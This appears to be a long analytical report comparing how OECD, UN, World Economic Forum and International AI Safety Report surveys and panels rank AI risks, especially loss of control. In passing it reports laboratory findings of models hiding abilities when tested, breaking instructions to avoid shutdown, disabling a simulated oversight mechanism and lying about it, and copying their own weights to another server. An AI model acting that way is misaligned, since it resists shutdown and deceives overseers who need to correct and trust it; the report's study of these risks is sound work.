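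The suspicion is plausible, but other explanations fit the high scores for safety just as well. Several members had spent years on the subject and may have scored it highly because of what they had learned, or the risks may really be that important. One test would be to ask members how well they know each subject and check whether their scores rise with familiarity. Even then, cause and effect would be hard to separate, because people tend to study the dangers they already consider serious.

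Members also pointed out that the survey had neglected the speed of change. If AI displaces ten million workers, governments have time to retrain many of them if it happens over 20 years, but not if it happens in two. A similar objection concerned human behaviour. An expert who expects people and institutions to adapt, for instance by learning to distrust video, will see less danger in deepfakes than one who doesn't. The survey gave members no common assumption on either point, so some differences in their scores may have come from different assumptions about the future rather than different opinions about a risk.

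One expert complained that the group undervalued new developments in the technology compared with longer-term questions. Others wanted the OECD to score funding separately from the rest of actionability, and to ask whether cities and businesses would adopt a solution, since a government may be able to afford a measure that nobody uses.

### The Hypermind forecasts

In response to the point about speed, the OECD promised forecasting exercises that would concentrate on time horizons. In 2024 its Strategic Foresight Unit hired Hypermind, a company that collects predictions from large groups of people. That June, Rafał Kierzenkowski, the OECD's counsellor for strategic foresight, told the expert group that the exercise would estimate the probability of the benefits and risks the group had identified. The OECD planned to compare the members' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with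 a proven record of accurate forecasts who need not know much about AI. Members would receive invitations in July. The OECD called the exercise experimental because it had not used the method before.

Forecasts could have given a separate probability for each risk, which the importance scores do not. Comparing forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters would also have helped to assess the complaint about familiarity. If the experts gave safety failures much higher probabilities, then either they knew something the superforecasters didn't or their closeness to the subject had inflated their estimates. For events with a deadline, the outcomes would eventually show which explanation was right.

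Forecasting a risk requires defining it as an event that either happens or doesn't. "Misaligned objectives" has no date and no clear test. A usable question might be whether a government will order a company to shut down an AI system before 2030 because the system resisted its operators. But that question covers only a small part of the original risk, and a low probability would be weak evidence about biased hiring software or disasters after 2030.

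Hypermind writes in its company history that the OECD project had a 2030 horizon. It says the results combined forecasts from its "champions", the company's best human forecasters, with those of an AI-powered "forecasting machine", and appeared in an OECD report called "Futures of Global AI Governance". It doesn't mention the OECD's expert group. The company may have left the group out because the page is meant to promote its own forecasters, or the planned comparison may never have happened.

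"Futures of Global AI Governance" was also the theme of a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on 15 and 16 October 2024. According to the OECD (2024), officials from member and non-member countries discussed a set of scenarios with business and trade union representatives. Schönstein later told the expert group that its scenarios had been a key input. Neither the OECD's page on the meeting nor Hypermind's history includes any probabilities, so readers cannot use them to check whether the forecasters considered the experts' most important risks likely.

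## The United Nations advisory body's survey and the scientific panel that followed

The OECD published its ten risks without scores. The United Nations published far more about its own survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check of May 2024, including average ratings for 14 harms by region and gender. Loss of control ranked 13th. Two years later, a UN scientific panel made loss of control one of its main warnings, in a jointly written report rather than a survey.

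### Who answered the Pulse Check

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI commissioned the poll, and the office of his technology envoy ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024. The body was formed in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. According to its final report, those invited included participants in its "deep dives", which were consultations on particular subjects, and experts suggested by early respondents and regional networks.

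This produced a wide but non-random sample. The deep dives covered subjects such as education, children, gender, farming and health. Three sessions were about peace and security, and none was about loss of control. About three quarters of the 348 respondents reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of technology, while 127 (36%) reported technical expertise in training or developing AI. The published results don't include a response rate. For a companion survey on AI's benefits that August, the office invited more than 1,000 people and 121 replied. If the risk poll had a similar response rate, people with strong feelings about AI may have been the most likely to answer.

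Half the respondents, 175 people, were nationals of the Western European and Others Group (WEOG), a UN category covering western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and a few other countries. Another 67 came from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from eastern Europe. The balance is less even by residence, because 38 people from other regions lived in WEOG countries. The respondents were 191 men, 155 women and two non-binary people.

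### The order of the 14 harms

Respondents rated their concern that each harm would worsen within 18 months, on a scale from 1 ("not concerned") to 5 ("very concerned"). When asked the same question about AI harms in general, 71% were concerned or very concerned. Half had become more worried over the previous three months, and almost nobody had become less worried.

The table keeps the advisory body's order, which seems to follow the average rating. The percentages from seventh place down are sums of two rounded figures, so they may be off by one percentage point.

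| Place | Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, WEOG | Average, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| 2 | Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| 3 | Inequality from unequal control and ownership of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| 4 | Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| 5 | Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
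| 6 | Use by states that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| 7 | Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| 8 | Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| 9 | Use by companies that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| 10 | Violation of intellectual property rights | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 |
| 11 | Environmental harms | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| 12 | Harms to labour | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
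| 13 | Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| 14 | Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

At the top of the ranking, only three percentage points, or about ten respondents, separate information integrity from armed conflict. The order is much clearer at the bottom, where ten points separate harms to labour from unintended autonomous actions, the category that includes loss of control.

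The experts ranked unintended autonomous actions low but did not dismiss the danger. The average rating was just above 3, or "somewhat concerned". The question covered only the period to late 2025, so an expert who expected people to lose control of AI in 2035 could still have given it a 1. Some respondents expected the problem sooner. Among those very concerned about either of the two unintended harms, one in six wrote that AI agents would have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

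Technical knowledge made little difference to the ratings. Respondents who had trained or developed AI were slightly less worried than the rest about most harms. Their ratings for the two unintended harms were within 0.05 points of the whole panel's, so the lawyers and policy specialists on the panel don't account for the low ranking of loss of control.

### Region and gender

Information integrity ranked first overall because of respondents from WEOG countries, who made up half the sample. Among the other respondents, armed conflict came first and information integrity third, just behind inequality. The difference comes mainly from Africa and Latin America, where armed conflict averaged 4.45 and 4.43. Respondents from Asia and the Pacific, like those from WEOG countries, put information integrity first. If people from outside WEOG had made up well over four fifths of the sample instead of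 half, with the same mix of regions, armed conflict would have ranked first overall.

Loss of control ranked low everywhere. WEOG respondents put its category last of the 14, while it came 12th both in Asia and the Pacific, ahead of environmental harms, and in Latin America, ahead of intellectual property. The gap between WEOG and the other respondents was about a third of a point, among the largest for any harm. These results run against the common assumption that it is mainly rich Western countries that worry about runaway AI. The regional samples are small, however, and with only 30 Latin American respondents, a few different answers could change a ranking by a place or two.

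Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms. The gaps were largest for human rights violations (0.63 points), discrimination (0.60) and the environment (0.54). For unintended autonomous actions, women averaged 3.26 and men 3.01. Women ranked information integrity clearly first, while men ranked armed conflict 0.03 points above it. More of the men had technical backgrounds and more of the women worked on policy or law, which could explain some of the difference. But on the general question about AI harms, women were more concerned than men both among people with technical expertise and among those without it.

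The advisory body cited these differences as a reason to make panels inclusive, and its data support that. If the survey had included only men, or only people from outside WEOG, the top concern would have been war instead of disinformation. Loss of control would not have ranked near the top with any such change in the panel.

### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

The advisory body did not treat the poll as its list of priorities. It called a complete list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand" and preferred to ask who could be harmed, where, and who should answer for it. Its own classification has four headings:

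- Individuals, whose dignity, safety, opportunities or rights AI could damage
- Politics and society, including democracy, security, trust and the treatment of groups
- The economy, including concentrated power, dependence on technology and financial stability
- The environment, mainly through the use of energy, water and minerals

The Pulse Check used the same approach in an open question on which people or systems respondents were particularly worried about over the next 18 months. Of the 188 who gave a meaningful answer, 46 mentioned the global South and 43 mentioned marginalised communities. Others named children, women and people whose jobs AI could automate.

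This way of sorting helps with harms that affect some groups more than others. A ministry can more easily decide what to do about sexualised deepfakes of girls, which involve particular victims, schools and platforms, than about "disinformation" in general. For children, the body could then propose impact assessments and limits on addictive design.

Grouping risks by who or what is exposed works less well for a danger that threatens everyone. None of the four headings covers humanity as a whole, so extinction has no obvious place. Loss of control is spread across several entries, including "loss of human autonomy" under individuals and "technological dependency" under the economy. A government that starts by looking for the most exposed group may never consider a risk that everyone faces equally.

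The body's choice of time period had a similar effect. It wrote that some people it met feared "even extinction", but that it had concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks because it did not know what the future would bring. The report presents extinction as other people's fear, and neither rates its probability nor argues that it is unlikely.

The body returns to loss of control near the end of its report, where it discusses whether the world needs an international AI agency, the strongest institution it considered. It did not recommend one in 2024, but it suggested that the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems" could be a reason to create one, and it warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might leave any response too late. Loss of control ranked 13th among the harms in the survey, but a government can think a disaster unlikely within 18 months and still want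 to prepare for it.

### The scientific panel of 2026

The advisory body's first recommendation was an independent scientific panel, and the UN General Assembly established one in 2025. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, reports that its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio, who had belonged to the OECD's expert group, co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members took up their posts in February 2026 and released their first findings on 1 July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Ressa said they had written it in "about a month and a half".

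The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* lists seven domains:

1. AI science and its likely direction
2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. The economy
4. Security, systems and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability

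The panel's executive summary does not score these subjects or order them by importance. Panel members say only that they focus on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, which is a judgement about what to include.

The panel's mandate also discourages ranking, because its members may write what is relevant to policy but may not recommend policies. At the United Nations briefing on the report, Bengio explained that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences. A ranking would mix them, because the members would have to weigh different kinds of harm, such as a small chance of losing control of AI and the abuse of children that is already happening, and science can't determine which matters more.

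### How the panel treats loss of control

The panel discusses loss of control mainly in connection with AI agents. The United Nations report puts it first among the issues that agents raise. According to the report, the risk grows as people give agents more freedom. Safety tests are meant to catch dangerous behaviour, but some models can recognise a test and hide their abilities. Developers also use AI to write much of the code for new AI, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress. Systems that might eventually outsmart people would be harder to control.

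As evidence, the panel's members cite laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They conclude that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Such experiments show that this behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use or how likely it is to end in disaster, and the panel gives no probability for either.

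The executive summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes" if safeguards continue to lag behind capabilities, but it gives no threshold for what counts as catastrophic and does not mention extinction. Like the OECD, the panel uses "misalignment" broadly, to include bias, deception and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The panel links sycophancy to several deaths. Misalignment in this sense is already harming people, while the most severe forms of loss of control are still a possible future harm.

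### Disagreement and the "floor"

The panel's mandate requires it to record scientific disagreements as well as consensus. It does this best in economics. The members report forecasts of AI's effect on productivity that differ by a factor of about ten, and they use a large survey of economists and other forecasters to show the middle view. They say most of the disagreement is about how labour markets will absorb AI rather than whether AI will advance. They also compare American figures, which show fewer jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, with Danish data, which show almost no effect.

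Their passages on agents contain no comparable range. Readers learn that the risk of losing control "grows significantly", but not how much the members disagree about its size. Bengio was more open about uncertainty at the briefing. He said some researchers believe AI progress has plateaued, though he saw no evidence of this, while others expect rapid growth to continue. He called himself agnostic about forecasts that AI could be improving itself within two years.

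Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on". She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre rather than towards the most alarming claim, because contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

Suppose, to illustrate her argument, that five members put the chance of a disaster from uncontrolled AI at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. If every member has to accept the wording, they can write that the chance is at least 1%, or that nobody can rule out a disaster. Either statement understates what four of the five believe. The agreed text would include neither the average estimate, 11.6%, nor the highest, 40%, because some members would reject both figures.

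The panel's actual rule was looser. According to its disclaimer, the report reflects a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. Some sentences may therefore go further than a few members would have gone alone. Ressa's floor probably describes what most members accept, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum for all 40. Compromise can also remove reassuring claims, so a member who thinks fears about control are exaggerated may find the report too alarming.

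The co-chairs went further when they spoke for themselves. In a United Nations press release (2026), Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high. Bengio said that science can't guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The executive summary's sentence about guarantees is narrower and concerns whether agents will violate their instructions. Shein's article nevertheless presents Bengio's broader claim as the conclusion of the whole assessment.

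### What a poll and a joint text can convey

The Pulse Check shows how the experts' opinions were distributed: 42% were concerned about unintended autonomous actions, and 16% were very concerned. Readers can also compare responses from Africa and Asia, or from men and women. The panel's report gives no such breakdowns, so its sentence about losing control could be the same whether 39 members fear it or only 25.

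The panel can give reasons for its conclusions, but the survey ratings don't show why respondents chose them. One respondent may have rated loss of control a 2 because it seemed decades away, and another because companies seemed able to prevent it. Those reasons have different implications for policy, but both answers are recorded as a 2. A reader who doubts the panel's warning can check whether the experiments behind it support the conclusion.

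A written report can also explain how risks affect one another. For example, an AI system that deceives its testers makes every other dangerous ability harder to detect, including skill at cyberattacks. Respondents to the Pulse Check rated deceptive AI and malicious use separately, so they could explain only in free-text answers that deceptive AI makes malicious use worse.

The panel's text doesn't score the risks, so readers have to decide which matter most, and summaries can change the emphasis. UN News' *‘The science is here’* highlights six of the panel's warnings, three of them about control over AI systems. It omits AI-generated child sexual abuse material, the first example of harm in the panel's own summary. Someone who read only the news story could reasonably think the panel had ranked loss of control highest.

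The two documents do not show that experts moved loss of control from 13th place to near the top in two years, because the people, period and method all differed. AI agents had also become far more capable, which may have changed some experts' minds. In 2024 the advisory body proposed an annual risk survey of the world's experts to help set the agenda for governments' talks on AI, and this could have helped to measure such changes. According to the 2026 press release, the panel will produce regular assessments and thematic briefs, but the release does not mention a survey.

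## AI in surveys of all global risks

The G7, OECD and UN advisory body surveys covered only AI risks, so their results don't show whether experts were more or less worried about these risks than about pandemics or climate change. Two larger surveys put AI on the same list as war, disease and climate change. In both, AI's rank depends heavily on the question asked.

### The two panels

For its first Global Risk Report, published in 2025, the United Nations surveyed people from 136 countries between February and May 2024 and kept 1,111 responses. They came from 436 risk experts and academics, 387 people in civil society, 106 in companies, 86 UN staff, 83 official representatives of member states and 13 others. The National University of Singapore led the design of the method and the analysis.

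Respondents rated each of 28 risks from 1 to 7 for how likely it was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, and again for how severe its impact would be if it occurred. The UN combined the two ratings into an "importance" score, probably by multiplying them, since the scores run from 23.4 to 37.2 and two seven-point ratings can't add up to more than 14.

The other survey appears in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The Forum is a Swiss foundation, not an intergovernmental body. It is financed largely by big companies and best known for its annual meeting in Davos, and its findings don't bind any government. Officials still have practical reasons to cite the report. It has come out every year for two decades, so they can follow a risk over time, and it ranks all kinds of risk together, which the UN did not do until 2025. The European Commission's website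 for development cooperation hosts a copy, and the UN consulted the Forum while preparing its own report.

The Forum used 1,302 responses from August and September 2025, of which 38% came from business and 10% from government. Respondents rated the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks from 1 to 7, once over two years and once over ten. The Forum then took a simple average of the scores. In a separate question, respondents chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

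Neither organisation looked specifically for AI experts. The United Nations (2024) told respondents in its questionnaire that they needed no specialised knowledge of any risk. That is reasonable, since hardly anyone is an expert on 28 subjects, but AI's rank may therefore reflect its general reputation as much as evidence about it.

### Misinformation is a separate item

The table shows the items closest to AI. For preparedness, 1 means that respondents considered international institutions the least prepared.

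| Item | UN: importance, of 28 | UN: least prepared, of 28 | Forum: two years, of 33 | Forum: ten years, of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Harms from AI | 17 (with other frontier technologies) | 8 (with other frontier technologies) | 30 | 5 |
| Harms from other frontier technologies | – | – | 33 | 25 |
| Cybersecurity failures | 14 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
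| Concentration of power or resources through technology | 19 | 6 | 15 | 11 |

Misinformation ranks high in every column, but this isn't a ranking of AI. The definitions of misinformation in these surveys don't mention AI, so someone worried about state television or dishonest politicians would also give it a high score. In the Pulse Check, by contrast, respondents rated damage to information integrity as a harm from AI. Combining misinformation with the AI item would make AI look like a top concern over two years, when the Forum's panel ranked harms from AI technologies themselves near the bottom.

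The AI and misinformation items partly overlap, because the UN's definition of the AI item lists "misinformation issues" as an example. A respondent worried about deepfakes could have counted them under both headings, or only under misinformation.

AI's 17th place in the UN survey also makes respondents seem less concerned about it than they were. AI scored 31.0, against 37.2 for the top risk, inaction on climate change. If each score is likelihood multiplied by severity, and respondents rated the two about equally, AI's score corresponds to roughly 5.6 on each seven-point scale and climate inaction's to roughly 6.1. Respondents considered AI harms both likely and severe, but they rated most other risks on the list similarly.

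AI's rank also varied by region. It was among the ten most important risks in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia, but not in Europe and North America. Like the Pulse Check, this result contradicts the idea that AI is mainly a Western concern, though the two regions where AI ranked in the top ten supplied only 90 and 71 responses.

### Two years and ten years

The Forum's survey is a useful test of how the time horizon affects a ranking because the same panel rated the same list of risks on the same scale for both the two-year and ten-year horizons. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Comparing the Pulse Check, which covered 18 months, with a survey about the next decade would also mean comparing different people and lists.

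The gap shows that this panel expects AI harms to become more serious relative to other dangers. It also shows that AI can rank near the bottom of a list when the time horizon is short, even if respondents take it very seriously. A short horizon may partly explain why loss of control ranks low in the Pulse Check.

The 25-place rise doesn't show how much worse the panel expects AI harms to become, because a rank also depends on the other risks. Biodiversity loss rose 24 places, from 26th to second, but its severity score increased more than AI's. Geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against rivals) fell from first to 19th, and each risk that overtook it gained a place as a result.

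The gap also doesn't show whether respondents expected AI harms to become more probable or more damaging. "Likely impact" could mean the damage if something happens, or that damage weighted by its probability. The period is ambiguous too, because respondents could rate either the total harm over the next ten years or how bad things would be around 2036. The total over ten years can't be smaller than the total over the first two, but the panel gave geoeconomic confrontation a lower score for ten years than for two. At least some respondents must therefore have rated how bad things would be around 2036.

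The World Economic Forum says AI may rank low over two years because respondents see its harms as relatively distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. The second explanation could also account for some of the rise. Respondents can file today's AI harms under specific headings, such as deepfakes under misinformation, but may put the harms of 2036 under the general AI heading because they don't know what those will look like. Part of the rise would then reflect how respondents sorted the harms rather than how serious they expected them to be.

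Asking everyone about both horizons may also have exaggerated the difference, because people who see two columns can feel they should answer them differently. The Forum could check this by randomly giving half the panel only the two-year question and the other half only the ten-year question. If the gap stayed about the same, the layout would not be the cause.

AI doesn't always rank near the bottom over a short horizon. In the same report, it came eighth when respondents chose the most likely global crisis of 2026, an even shorter period than two years. Only 4% chose it, or about 50 people, but most risks received fewer votes. A small group can raise a risk's rank more easily in a count of first choices than in an average, which combines the group's high scores with everyone else's.

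The Forum also asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to name the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI made the top five in 20 countries and came first in three, including Germany. These results show that many business leaders consider AI a near-term danger, but they don't contradict AI's 30th place, because the leaders were judging national threats rather than global ones and the Forum counted their choices instead of averaging severity scores.

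The UN's respondents looked ahead to 2050 but ranked AI only 17th, so a long horizon doesn't guarantee a high rank. This may be partly because they answered more than a year before the Forum's panel, and because many environmental dangers also grow over 25 years. The UN also combined AI with other frontier technologies, which the Forum's panel ranked only 25th over ten years. Respondents worried about AI but not about quantum computing may have scored the combined item lower than they would have scored AI alone.

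### Importance and preparedness

The UN asked separately how well international institutions could deal with each risk. Every respondent received five risks at random and rated, from 1 to 7, how well these institutions could identify each one in advance, make it less likely and limit its damage. The UN averaged the three ratings.

Ranking the risks by lack of preparedness rather than importance gives a very different order. AI rises from 17th to eighth and cybersecurity failures from 14th to second, while inaction on climate change falls from first to last. Respondents thought institutions were best prepared for climate change, perhaps because governments have been negotiating over it for decades and have good data on it.

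The UN used both measures to identify 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks it considered important and poorly prepared for. AI is one of them, but seven risks that ranked above it for importance are not, including large-scale war and inaction on climate change.

The OECD dropped items from its scenarios if members thought governments could do little about them, whereas a low preparedness score made a risk more likely to appear on the UN's list. The two questions differ slightly, since the OECD asked what governments could achieve with enough political will and the UN asked how able institutions are. But a danger that nobody knows how to control would probably score low on both, which would lower its priority for the OECD and raise it for the UN.

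AI's eighth place for preparedness is uncertain. Each person rated five random risks, so each risk received about 200 ratings at most. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error would be about 0.1. AI scored 4.1, and all the risks ranked fourth to tenth scored between 4.0 and 4.2, so chance could easily have changed their order. The question also covered only international institutions, so the answers don't show whether respondents thought AI companies or national governments were prepared.

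The UN repeated the survey for a second report in September 2026, with 1,300 respondents in 155 countries. Concern about AI and frontier technologies "rose sharply", according to the UN, and AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that AI ranked 24th of 28 for preparedness. That is fifth from the bottom, down from eighth from the bottom in the first survey.

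With so many measures, headline writers can easily confuse them. A UN News article republished by allAfrica (2026) has a headline saying that the world fears major war more than any other risk, but the article reports that respondents still rated inaction on climate change the most important. Xinhua makes clear that war had risen 16 places for imminence. Similarly, IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, called AI a top risk for 2025 to 2031 when it announced the first survey's results. That matches the question about timing, in which 42% of respondents expected AI to cause significant harm within one to seven years, more than for any other risk. Misinformation couldn't have come first on that measure, because 84% thought it was already happening.

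### One item for every AI harm

Neither survey has an item for misalignment or loss of control. The Forum defines its AI risk as "intended or unintended negative consequences" of advances in AI for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. The UN's definition is similar and gives inequality, bias, conflicts and misinformation as examples. Both definitions are broad enough to include an AI system escaping human control, but neither mentions this.

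A respondent who fears mass unemployment and one who fears an AI takeover therefore rate the same item. Suppose that in one panel of 100 people, 90 give AI a 4 because of job losses and 10 give it a 7 because of loss of control. In a second panel of 100, everyone is thinking of job losses, and 70 people give AI a 4 and 30 give it a 5. Both panels average 4.3, although only the first includes people worried about loss of control.

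Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If fear of losing control of AI doubled while fear of job losses faded, the average might not change. The sharp rise in concern that the UN found in 2026 could come from AI agents, layoffs, military uses or all three, and each would need different policies.

The UN's list of examples may also have drawn attention away from alignment. Respondents could read the definition by hovering over the item, and those who did saw four familiar social problems. Researchers could test this by adding loss of control to the examples for a random half of the panel. A higher score in that half would suggest that the original wording had led people to overlook loss of control, although the score could also rise because the new example alarmed people who had already considered the danger and dismissed it.

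Separate items for different AI risks would make the results clearer but lengthen the survey. The UN had already cut more than 100 candidate risks to 28, and its questionnaire took about 25 minutes. Splitting AI into several items could also change how important it seems. Five AI risks in the middle of a list might look less urgent than one near the top, or more urgent because there are five of them.

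The Forum discusses loss of control in a chapter on AI and calls it the "ultimate threat to societies". The chapter mainly describes a gradual shift of power as AI agents take over functions that people once performed. This is closer to the passive form of loss of control than to a system that resists shutdown. The chapter's assessment draws on published research and experts' views. The same report ranks AI fifth over ten years, but that ranking can't support the chapter's claim because the Forum never asked its panel to rate loss of control.

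## The International AI Safety Report and the national safety institutes

The *International AI Safety Report*'s writers decide which risks to cover, and governments decide what their national AI institutes study, in both cases without a vote. Loss of control ranked 13th of 14 in the UN's 2024 poll, but it has its own section in the safety report and its own research team at the British institute.

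### Who writes the report

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio traces his mandate as chair to a resolution at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and names the UN's climate science panel as the inspiration. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser. The list that Bengio and colleagues print includes China but not the United States, which commented on earlier drafts and declined to back the final text. Australia's adviser was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the country's Department of Industry (*International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

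The advisers give "technical feedback only". A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists read the early drafts. The advisers then comment on a combined version, as do a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

The report also has close ties to the British institute. The UK government commissioned it, and its secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The secretariat's role is operational, so this doesn't mean the institute chose the content. Still, if the report and the institute both treat loss of control as a serious subject, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

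### What the report covers

The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. It excludes software that only screens CVs, however much discrimination that software causes. The report groups risks by how the harm comes about. In malicious use, somebody uses AI to do damage. In a malfunction, the system does something its operators didn't want. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, and can arise even if every system works as intended.

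The table compares the risks that had their own sections in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) with those in the 2026 edition.

| Category | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
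| Systemic risks | Labour markets; global research divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; human autonomy |

The 2026 report covers eight risks, down from 13 in 2025. It kept all four kinds of malicious use but cut the systemic risks from six to two. Bengio and colleagues explain that they concentrated on emerging risks because policymakers find it hardest to act where scientific understanding is weakest. The 2025 report listed biased outputs and privacy violations among harms that were "already well established". Under the 2026 approach, good evidence that a harm exists can therefore count against including it.

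Section length is no better a guide to importance. Loss of control gets about eight pages in the 2026 edition, more than any other risk. The longest risk section in the 2025 edition, at about 11 pages, was on the environment, a subject the next edition dropped.

The International AI Safety Report places loss of control under malfunctions, beside more ordinary failures such as invented facts and faulty code. That section covers the active form, but the report discusses some passive forms under human autonomy. A system that somebody has instructed to escape control looks more like malicious use. Someone measuring how much of the report covers loss of control would therefore have to search all three categories.

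### How the wording on loss of control changed

The series began with the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which described the likelihood of extreme control failures as "highly contentious". The report said that expert opinion could offer guidance where studies were scarce but could not replace research.

By January 2025, the report distinguished three expert opinions about loss of control in the next several years. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the passage, in which some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because it could be so severe. The equivalent passage in the 2026 edition omits the reference to the next several years and describes only two groups, experts who find such scenarios implausible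 and experts who find them likely enough to merit attention.

None of these passages gives the number of experts who hold each opinion. Fewer experts may now think loss of control is likely, or the writers may only have shortened a sentence. A survey that asked the same people both times would show which.

The International AI Safety Report concludes that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape control, but not at levels that would let them do so. In one laboratory study, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to a new server. Such models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing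 power.

This judgement rests on research published before December 2025. By then, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of task they could manage had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a statement about what "current systems" cannot do quickly becomes outdated.

### Why the experts disagree

Experts may disagree because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. The 2025 edition says that some experts think dangers such as large-scale job losses, AI-enabled attacks and loss of control are decades away, while others expect society-wide harm within a few years. The 2026 edition also sets out four OECD scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to faster progress.

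But speed isn't the main explanation in the 2026 section on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to the three conditions for active loss of control: capability, a harmful tendency and opportunity. The probability of all three occurring is

P(loss of control) = P(capability) × P(harmful tendency, given capability) × P(opportunity, given both)

Suppose two experts agree there is an 80% chance that AI will have the necessary abilities by 2035, and a 50% chance that a dangerous system would get the access it needs. One puts the chance of a harmful tendency at 50% and the other at 2%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 20% for the first expert and 0.8% for the second, a 25-fold difference, although they agree on how fast AI will progress.

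Different evidence would settle the dispute over each condition. Tests of new models show how fast abilities are growing. Settling disagreements about harmful tendencies requires experiments on how training shapes a system's goals. Opportunity depends mostly on people's decisions, such as whether a company gives an AI agent access to an electricity grid or a cloud computing account, and with what permissions. The International AI Safety Report says competition is likely to push companies towards granting access before they have good safeguards.

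*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that respondents tended to see AI either as an agent that people can't control or as a tool that they can, and that these outlooks correlated strongly with how fast they wanted AGI to arrive. Experts who knew less about AI safety research also gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. That could mean that not knowing the research makes experts complacent, or that people who already doubt the danger don't read about it. Either way, giving all respondents the same time horizon removes only part of the disagreement.

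### Why there is no ranking

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says governments started the series so that institutions could respond to risks in proportion to their severity and likelihood. This would require an estimate of both for every risk, but according to the report, systematic data on the frequency and severity of most AI harms remain limited. The kind of evidence also varies, from documented cases for AI-assisted fraud to laboratory studies, models and theory for loss of control.

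Experts disagree so widely about the probability of loss of control that this alone could prevent a ranking, because choosing a position for it would mean siding with some experts over others. Suppose one expert puts the probability at 10% and ranks loss of control first by expected harm. Another who agrees about the severity but puts the probability at 0.01% would calculate an expected harm 1,000 times lower, and might rank it last.

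Like the members of the UN's scientific panel, the writers avoid recommending policies, which also discourages ranking. They want policymakers in different countries to apply their own values to the same evidence. Yoshua Bengio told Transformer in an interview about the series that the next step was up to policymakers. Sayash Kapoor, who contributed to the series, told Princeton, his university, that setting out where experts disagree is useful in itself, because those areas often need more work.

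### The British institute

National institutes can't leave the choice open in this way, because they have to decide whom to hire and what to test. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its original task, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, included building the "sociotechnical infrastructure" needed to understand and govern advanced AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), an article by the trade association techUK, the change brought a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security.

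The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* appeared that May and names six areas of risk. Three concern misuse: cyberattacks, crime, and "dual-use science", meaning scientific abilities that people could use to cause harm. The other three are autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience, and the list does not include bias.

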